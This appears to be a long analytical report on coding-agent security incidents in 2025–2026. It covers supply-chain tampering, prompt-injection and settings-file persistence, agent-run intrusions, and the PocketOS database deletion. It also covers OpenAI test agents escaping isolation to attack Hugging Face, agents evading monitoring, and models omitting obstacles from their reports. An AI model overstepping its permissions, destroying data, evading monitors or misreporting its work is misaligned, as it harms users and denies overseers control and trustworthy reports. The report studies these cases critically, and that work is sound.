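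After the report drew attention, xAI added an option to refuse data retention and promised to delete the code it had kept, though it was unclear whether it would tell users when it had done so. The option applies to one session at a time and affects only retention, so the agent still uploads code unless the user sets a separate flag, `disable_codebase_upload`. A company that read only the word "privacy" in the settings could easily believe its code was staying on its own machines.

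### Who is responsible

Anthropic rejected Wiz's GhostApproval report as "outside our current threat model". A *threat model* is the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts, and in Wiz's test the user had also approved the edit. In Anthropic's view, Claude Code is not meant to protect someone who gives both permissions inside a malicious folder.

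Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information, and that a user who approves a change to `project_settings.json` has not agreed to change the list of login keys. It also said that "the majority of vendors" chose to fix the flaw. At the time of publication, three of the six had done so, including Google, which, as SecurityWeek notes, owns Wiz.

Anthropic has a reasonable point about trusted folders. If the web shop's owner downloads a malicious project and lets an agent run its tests, the test file can rewrite the login keys without a link. GhostApproval adds the most danger for careful users, who refuse to run a stranger's code but will approve an edit that looks harmless. The approval prompt is meant to protect these users, but it can't if it names the wrong file. The harness can find a link's real target instantly, whereas a user would have to check every file by hand.

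Anthropic told Wiz in July that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, released nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. Wiz's results list a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.42, so the first warning may not have covered this case. Wiz says that versions from 2.1.173 onward show the real target before writing to sensitive files.

In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* described a regression in the trust dialog that let a downloaded project run code outside the sandbox after one keypress. In automated pipelines, where no dialog appears, the project needed no keypress, so it is hard to argue that the user had accepted the risk.

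*It's not a bug, it's spec*, a blog post by a programmer named Kwon, describes a prompt injection that rewrites the file listing an agent's MCP connections and so runs the attacker's code as soon as the user opens a project. Kwon says that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs for their own tools because changing the file "requires explicit user permission". Kwon replies that users usually give this permission simply by installing the program. The refusal matters because many companies rely on CVE numbers to learn which software to update.

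Responsibility is even harder to assign when a flaw involves two companies' products. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the security company Tenet used fake error reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors, to make agents run code. Sentry declined to fix the problem at its root, calling it "technically not defensible", and blocked one particular string instead. Sentry has a case for leaving the defence to the agents, because its service passes on error messages that it can't vouch for. But the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

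## Recorded attacks and criminal misuse

Attackers have tampered with coding agents before they reached customers, and some now use their own agents to break into companies. The most detailed accounts come from victims and security firms. Companies usually disclose how many people an attacker could have reached, and less often how many lost data or money, so an attack reported with a large number may have caused very little confirmed harm.

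### A deletion order in Amazon Q

In July 2025 someone tampered with Amazon Q, the coding agent of Amazon's cloud company AWS, adding an instruction to wipe users' machines. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the build system for the agent's editor extension had wider permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the public project, and the build system automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

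According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran whenever the extension started and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent with an order to return the machine to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the call, and AWS concluded that no customer's system had changed. TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* reports that the version was available from 17 to 19 July, and that a person claiming to be the author said they had disabled the order on purpose to expose Amazon's lax security. That claim is hard to check because the code would look the same if the error were accidental.

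Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 was exposed, but AWS did not say how many people had installed it. AWS also changed its account within two days. In the first version of its notice, which the website TheNote (2025) copied, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a change and that end users were unaffected. Someone who read only that version could have concluded that the code never left Amazon's repository. By 25 July, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension.

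An attacker who can run code inside an extension doesn't need an agent to delete files. An ordinary deletion program would have been more reliable, because it would have worked even if the user hadn't installed the command-line agent. But the agent would have saved the attacker some work, who could have told it in one English sentence to look for whatever cloud accounts each user had. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told TechTarget that AI was only the bait and that the real faults were unmanaged credentials and weak isolation. David Strauss of the web company Pantheon pointed to a newer problem. A line of plain text can now change what a program does, and a reviewer looking for suspicious code may let it through.

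### Worms in the settings files

Programmers build most software partly from *packages*, reusable code that they download from public registries. A package worm typically steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of that developer's packages, which infect the people who install them.

Two such worms spread in 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud in May and Miasma in June. SC Media, summarising a quarterly review by the OWASP security project, reports that Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million total downloads, though most of those downloads presumably delivered clean versions. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited amount of credential material, and the company then replaced its certificates. In the Miasma attack, attackers put backdoors in 32 of Red Hat's packages for cloud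 services. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories as a precaution, so that figure is not a count of victims.

Both waves exploited development infrastructure, and the malware also used the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor to keep running. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes Google's findings about a North Korean group that later used such a file in attacks on cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The group changed `.claude/settings.json`, a file in which users can list commands for the harness to run automatically, so that the harness downloaded a backdoor each time the victim started Claude Code. A programmer who removed an infected package but left such a file in place would let the attacker back in the next time the tool started.

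As with Plugin4Shell, a model that resists prompt injection would not help, because the harness runs the command before the model reads anything. Attackers have long hidden commands in the files that a terminal runs at start-up, and the agent gives them another hiding place that many users don't yet think to check. The worms could steal credentials and spread even on machines with no agent.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

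On 29 October 2026, Cursor's own marketplace for editor extensions served a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under the official name from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

Cursor traced the attack to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other companies. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes much of Cursor's explanation. The figures in the table are Cursor's, as reported by Rojas and in TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. The list of internal data comes from Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

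| What the attacker used | What it opened | How many people it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025 | Under 0.05% of users |
| Unredacted credentials in those records | Cursor's internal tools, with archived code, some support data and conversation summaries | The credentials came from under 0.01% of customers |
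| A credential found in the internal data | The cache that delivers extensions to users | At most 5,000 users |

Cursor noticed the earlier activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials it knew of. TecnoAndroid reports that by then the attacker had a credential that allowed publishing to the marketplace.

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes how it added the attacker's key to `authorized_keys`, the same file that Wiz targeted in GhostApproval, and opened a tunnel for the attacker to connect through. It also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. It did not send their values, but the attacker could use the names to decide which machines to search first.

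A mistake in the code limited the damage. On a Mac, the malware tried to check whether remote login was off, but it lacked the administrator rights to do so. It got an error and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. Cursor said that the attacker could not have logged in to most of the Windows and Mac machines. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) notes that the other steps still worked. The malware installed the key, arranged to restart itself and sent out information about the machine. A Mac with remote login already on was open to the attacker.

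The 5,000 is therefore an upper limit on the number of people who received the extension. The number of machines the attacker entered remains unknown. The companies also disagreed about where the extension had appeared. Phorion, the security firm that found it, said it was on Open VSX, a public marketplace that several other editors rely on. Cursor said Open VSX was unaffected, and Ax Sharma of Manifold Security also disputed Phorion's account. If Phorion is right, people who had never used Cursor could also have received the extension.

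The backdoor could run without an agent. In 2025 a developer installed a fake extension for the Solidity programming language in Cursor and lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. No confirmed loss tied to the Claude Code copy has yet been as large. The consultancy Thoughtworks compares the method to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which one trusted update gave attackers a way into thousands of organisations.

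Agents contributed to the first steps of the attack. Cursor kept the session records of users who had not switched on its Privacy Mode, and could use them for training. Such records can contain any password or key that the agent read during the job. The attacker got into Cursor's internal tools using a very small share of these records.

Fireworks' other customers suffered more ordinary thefts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data at Uber without triggering Uber's alerts, and that the exposed data also included chats with Notion's AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that their personal data was stolen. That is about 30 times the maximum number of people who could have received the tampered extension, and the theft did not require a coding agent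 to run.

### Stolen keys at OpenCode

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that can use models from many developers. Its optional web service, Console, stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google so that colleagues can share them. On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old system that held some of these keys.

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains that anyone with a copy of a stolen key can run models at the owner's expense until the provider cancels it. Setting a spending limit in Console or deleting the key from it doesn't help, because the thief uses the key directly with the provider.

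OpenCode said that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, but didn't give a number. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes the company's chief executive as claiming 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole. The 1.4% can't be applied to that total, because most people can use OpenCode without Console. Keys that users had saved in the program on their own computers never reached the company.

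Some losses are fairly well supported, although the amounts come from users. One user reported charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic, and another reported a loss of $1,700. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* reports that Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, while OpenAI said it was returning credits that the attackers had used. OpenCode said only that keys "may have been exposed".

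None of this required an agent. The intruder could have stolen the keys from any company that stored them, and victims who had used their keys for a chatbot would have lost the same money. A spending limit at the provider would have made a difference, but better sandboxes and approval prompts in OpenCode's agent would not have.

OpenCode connected the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack". *Distillation* means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in September that laboratories behind such campaigns use stolen keys, among other things, so the connection is possible. But OpenCode didn't explain it, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari*, objected to using the term for a cyberattack to steal keys. Thieves can also resell access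 to the models, which security firms call *LLMjacking*.

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) traces the use of two corporate keys stolen in one of that month's breaches. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request. For several days they sent only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked. Then one key was used to send about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. The second was used to send about 1.7 million in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). At list prices, the use of both keys cost more than $100,000. A company that checked its bill once a month would have noticed too late, and the first few days of light traffic would have been easy to overlook even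 in a daily report.

Infobae counts at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents in October and early November. One of them, Zeabur, said it would close as a result, one of the most serious confirmed consequences among the cases here. Read and McCarthy of Wiz found no flaw common to all the breaches. The companies blamed causes including stolen credentials, an old system and an outside supplier.

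Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs that a "swarm" of agents had attacked them. If they are right, agents may have made the break-ins faster or cheaper, even though the weaknesses exploited were ordinary. When Read and McCarthy wrote, most of the companies had published too little technical detail for outsiders to judge.

### Agents that carry out the break-in

The best-known claim that an agent carried out most of an attack comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group responsible, which it called GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

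Human operators chose the targets and built the harness, which connected the agent to mostly standard, open-source hacking tools. They told Claude that it worked for a security firm testing a client's defences, and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. The agent then scanned networks, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by its value to the spies. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation or to decide which data to take.

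Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People made the few remaining decisions, which were probably the ones that needed the most judgement. Some of the agent's results were false, such as passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check them. A skilled team could have carried out the same intrusions with the same tools, but the agent let a few people work on many targets at once.

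Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given them almost nothing they could verify. The report named no victims and included no *indicators of compromise*, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other companies could have looked for in their own logs. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which said the agent had made thousands of requests per second. The agent had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had some reason to withhold details about victims. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing, but reporting that the agent can run an espionage campaign also advertises its capabilities, which makes the admission less damaging than it first appears.

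By late 2026 there was much more evidence from outside Anthropic that attackers use agents in this way, although it doesn't confirm the details of GTG-1002. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source harness for testing a company's defences, which criminals had used since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and others. Three days later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws on cases handled by Google's incident-response company, Mandiant.

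McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, describe an ARTEX operator whom Wiz linked, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. In one case, the operator used stolen credentials to create new branches in a company's code repositories, which triggered the automated build system. Because the company's cloud trusted that system, the builds could collect and reveal its secrets. At the same time, the operator used a token stolen from a running application to start a program with access to all of a server's files. The program gathered more tokens, one of which eventually led to full control of a cluster of servers.

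Experienced intruders have known each of these steps for years. The agent framework seems to add the ability to try many of them in parallel, at many companies, and to change course according to the results. Older scanning programs could also probe thousands of systems, but a person usually had to work out what to do after finding a way in.

The attacks were also clumsy. The agents sent so many requests and probed so many pages that ordinary security rules detected them. They also labelled their work with names that began with `pentest-` and a running task number. ARTEX's control panel was originally open to the internet, often with the default password, which let investigators read one operator's logs. A careful human intruder would have left fewer traces. Attackers who don't mind being discovered may still use such agents, because stealing a key takes less time than a security team needs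 to respond.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server, reported by Google, with a program called `exploit_agent` that used several language models. When the developers of a popular web application announced a security patch, the program acted without human involvement. It compared the old and new code, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an attack on the old version and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is not known how many sites the program broke into without help.

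People have long compared patches to find flaws, which is easier than finding a new flaw because the patch shows where to look. The agent shortens the time between the announcement and the attack, so website owners have less time to install the patch. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google's previous report described only early efforts, such as partly automated scanning. The phrase "without a human in the loop" applies to finding and exploiting the flaw, but someone still had to set up the program. A comment in Russian in its configuration file showed where to enter the keys for the models.

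Google also found that attackers had used 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. This may owe something to AI, but a count of flaws can't show how the attackers found them, and one month is a short record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. (The headline kept only the shorter period.)

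Google and its subsidiary Wiz both sell protection against such attacks, so they aren't independent sources. McCarthy and Ramati write that requests for Wiz's incident-response team had tripled, and that another twenty related incidents had come to light in three weeks. Publicity about the first cases could partly explain both figures. The technical traces are better evidence, because other companies can search for them in their own systems.

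### When safety filters block the defenders

Developers counter misuse mainly by making models refuse dangerous requests, but defenders have to ask about the same malicious code as attackers. In July 2026, Hugging Face's responders found that safety filters stopped models from analysing the break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenCode's team had the same problem in October. UA.News reports that attackers tried to get into OpenCode's systems continuously for 48 hours. The team used agents for defence until the models examining malicious code began to refuse.

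Developers' own tests can miss this problem. Anthropic's test of permitted security requests, for example, left out the extra filters a product may have. Real malware is also likely to trigger a filter more often than a request to check a website for weaknesses. Neither company has published a count of refusals or an estimate of the hours it lost, so it is unclear how much the refusals slowed the response.

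Attackers have several ways around the same filters. The server with `exploit_agent` had access to locally run models, where no provider can add a filter or close an account. Stolen keys are less useful for avoiding filters. In the thefts that Read and McCarthy followed, requests to Claude Fable failed while those to most other models succeeded, although the researchers don't say why.

OpenAI responded by giving OpenCode access to Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders whose models refuse less often. OpenCode's co-founder, Dax Raad, said this made it easier to investigate the attack. Vetted access of this kind, as with Anthropic's Mythos, lets a provider help a known security team without giving everyone the same abilities. But OpenCode gained access only after the attack had started, and a small company that has never heard of such a programme may spend the first hours of an emergency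 applying for it. The exemption is also attached to an account, and the thefts of October 2026 suggest that attackers could steal the keys to those accounts.

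## Recorded damage by agents without an attacker

Coding agents have also done damage when nobody was attacking or misusing them. Some cases are accidents in ordinary work, such as a deleted database. In others, agents reached real organisations' systems while developers were testing their models. Most of the evidence comes from the people and companies involved, several of whom had a reason to blame someone else.

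### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of its database to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The company was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

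1. The agent was working in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing, and ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed a token, a key for sending commands to Railway. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
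4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, which customers relied on, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still charging them.

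Crane blames Railway for deleting the volume without confirmation. A strict permission mode in Cursor would have required a person to approve the command before it ran, but Crane's post doesn't say whether PocketOS had enabled one.

### The founder's account and the host's

Crane published the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware quotes a message from 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

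| Question | Crane, before the recovery | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Everything, because every Railway token has full powers | Everything, because this token covered the whole account, but narrower tokens existed |
| Why did nothing stop the deletion? | Railway's interface for programs asked for no confirmation | That interface acted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
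| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere |
| Could Railway recover the data? | No answer after 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

In the last two rows, the accounts differ mostly because of what each writer knew at the time. They disagree more substantially about tokens, and both sides are partly right. Railway offered tokens that worked only in a single project or environment, but Crane wanted one that also limited what it could be used to do. If the web addresses belonged to the production environment, as seems likely, a token for that environment alone might still have allowed the production volume to be deleted. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up screens steered people towards more access than they needed.

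Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server instead. Its predefined tools prevent an agent from inventing new commands, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that these tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

Recovery also depended on the kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for the same recovery after a command had erased data inside a database. The reply was that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that situation. If the agent had instead deleted the data inside the database, PocketOS might not have recovered it.

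Early accounts of an incident can stay in circulation after they have been corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's timeline, where it refers to how long PocketOS had waited for an answer about recovery. A researcher who counted permanent data losses from such entries would wrongly include PocketOS.

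### Why the "confession" explains little

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines repeated it.

The reply is poor evidence of the cause of the deletion. When Crane asked the question, the harness ran the model again on a context that now included the rules, the deletion command and an accusation, and the model wrote a plausible continuation. It had access to the text it had produced earlier, but not to the computation that had led to the command. Another model given the same transcript would probably have written a similar apology for a deletion it had never carried out.

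Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable. The parts that can be checked independently are more useful. Railway confirms the command and the token. The reply also quotes one of the agent's rules, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the rule's wording doesn't clearly cover what happened, though a sensible programmer would apply it there too.

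What the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, because it could have influenced the command. But an agent's report of its work can still leave things out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Neither is the model used at PocketOS, but the finding is a reason to check any agent's summary against the log of its tool calls.

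### Other reported deletions

The PocketOS deletion had a well-known precedent. Landymore writes that in summer 2025 the owner of another software startup complained that Replit's coding agent had wiped a key company database. He also mentions an outage at Amazon Web Services after its in-house coding tool deleted an entire coding environment. The models behind the Replit case are long out of date, but PocketOS made much the same complaint about nine months later.

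A report from September 2026 has much weaker support. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online. The headline uses the word "allegedly", but the article treats the deletion as fact.

The agent deleted about 468 files a second. We can infer little about the agent from that rate, because one ordinary command can delete a folder of any size. The speed matters mainly because nobody watching could have stopped the deletion in time. Without the log, we can't tell whether the agent misread the request, the user gave it the wrong folder, or a script it ran had a bug.

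### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment. The models got out to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which it doesn't name.

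California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over about two and a half days. METR's investigation in August 2026 also found about 700 attackers, among roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Safety filters blocked some of Hugging Face's work in responding to the intrusion.

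OpenAI then reviewed what its models had done elsewhere, and in September it disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two incidents. At the Department of Education, agents found keys for requesting government data, though they gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Both agencies said they had found no harm to private data or systems. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI models, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

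The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026 and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If the June date is correct, agents had entered outside systems a month before they attacked Hugging Face. That would fit Bonta's claim that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warnings, but no court has ruled on any of these allegations.

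Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in Python's public registry, and the package ran on 15 outside systems. Such a package can affect people beyond the organisation the agent chose, because anyone can install it.

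The hacking incidents are weak evidence about how often an agent will damage a system during ordinary programming, because the testers wanted the models to attack something and the main error was the choice of target. PocketOS, by contrast, had asked for routine work. The government incidents are closer to ordinary use, since those agents were only supposed to gather information, but they also did less harm.

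The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8.2% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 14%).

The 19 actions were also unevenly distributed. If each had been equally likely to occur in any run, the expected number of runs with at least one would be:

`122 × (1 − e^(−19/122)) ≈ 18`

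The Institute found only 10. Some tasks may have led agents beyond their scope more often than others, or an agent that had done so once may have been more likely to do it again. Abdelwahab describes the second pattern at Railway, where an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse. Either way, the first unsanctioned action in a run is a good reason to stop the run rather than just undo that action.

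### What a rate below 0.01% means

Developers also monitor the agents their own staff use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 used certain workarounds for permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A *completion* is one reply from the model, so an agent produces one on each pass through its loop.

At one million completions a day, the 0.01% limit would allow up to 100 workarounds a day. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of a workaround, a job of 500 completions would have a 4.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). A thousand agents each doing such a job would produce about 50 workarounds. These volumes are invented, but jobs of that size are plausible given that Anthropic advertises runs with more than a thousand agents.

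The AI Security Institute's 8.2% is a share of whole runs, while the 0.01% is a share of completions. By the same arithmetic, a run of around 850 completions, each with a 0.01% chance of a workaround, would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one. Most of the apparent 820-fold gap could therefore come from the choice of unit. This doesn't mean that the results agree, because the two organisations counted different behaviour in different settings.

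Anthropic calculates its rate over all completions, including those in which the model had nothing to get around. If a permission check stopped the agent in one completion out of every 100, a rate of 0.01% of all completions would be 1% of those in which the agent was stopped. An owner who wants to know how an agent responds to being blocked needs the second rate.

The rate covers only what the monitor detects, and agents may be able to avoid monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. The finding concerns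 OpenAI, not Anthropic, and doesn't show that any agent had used the weakness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour with a simulated deployment based on internal Codex traffic. Real work is a better guide to a customer's risk than an invented hacking task, but OpenAI's staff are not typical customers.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

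After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code. On 18 August it said it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays".

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Sources differ on when it began. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to halt hours after it disclosed the government-site incidents on Friday 25 September. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, so either OpenAI stopped some work before it told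 the public or the two sources count from different events.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its own research environments. The agents found new flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that an attacker could have used to run code on other companies' systems. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and cut the training environments off from the internet, and Brotli has since released corrected versions.

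In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. Shelving a finished product is expensive, so the decision is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously.

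OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In a system card passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and, as noted above, both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model communicated poorly about completed work. GPT-6.2 Astra may do this better than GPT-6.1, but it appears to do it worse than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

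California sued the day before the release, under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of the more than 80 losses of control in the complaint as one violation, the penalty would be a little over $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

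In the same week, OpenAI named four outside evaluators that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will get access to resources such as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

### Permissions, instructions or training

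Crane blames Cursor and Railway, Railway partly blames the agent, and critics of AI companies often blame how those companies train their models. Each explanation accounts for part of the evidence.

The PocketOS mistake did so much damage because permissions were set carelessly. Without a token that could delete production data, the agent would have failed or asked for help. Errors in test set-up also let agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reach the internet. But careless permissions don't explain why the PocketOS agent looked for a token in an unrelated file, or why it treated deletion as a way to repair a login problem.

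Unclear instructions are a plausible cause in some cases. The agents that reposted the SEC's public information may not have been told where they could post it. At PocketOS, the quoted rule mentioned only Git. Clearer wording doesn't always help, though. Crane describes an earlier Cursor incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee called it a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. The harness therefore failed too, because it should have blocked the commands whatever the model wrote.

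The third explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards an agent for completing the task, so it learns to treat restrictions as obstacles. The PocketOS agent fits this pattern, since it hit a credential error and looked for a way around it. The Hugging Face attack fits better, because METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked. We would expect this from a model that had learned to pursue a score, although people taking tests also want to know how they will be marked.

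A better test is to keep the task and permissions the same and change only the model. OpenAI did this in the hacking test it built after the Hugging Face attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target while GPT-6 Astra did not. Permissions and instructions can't explain that difference, so the model itself matters a great deal. But the result doesn't show that rewards for finishing the task were the cause. To establish that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, penalise only one for exceeding its authority, and compare them.

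The explanations also combine, because an accident usually requires several things to go wrong. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month:

`10,000 tasks × 5% × 2% × 10% = 1 serious deletion a month`

In this made-up example, 5% of tasks run into an obstacle, the agent tries something destructive in 2% of those, and a token allows it to succeed in 10% of the attempts. Halving any of these rates would halve the number of deletions, so it makes little sense to argue about which one was the real cause. Customers can limit what the tokens allow right away, but only the developer can change the model's training.

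### Counting incidents without a denominator

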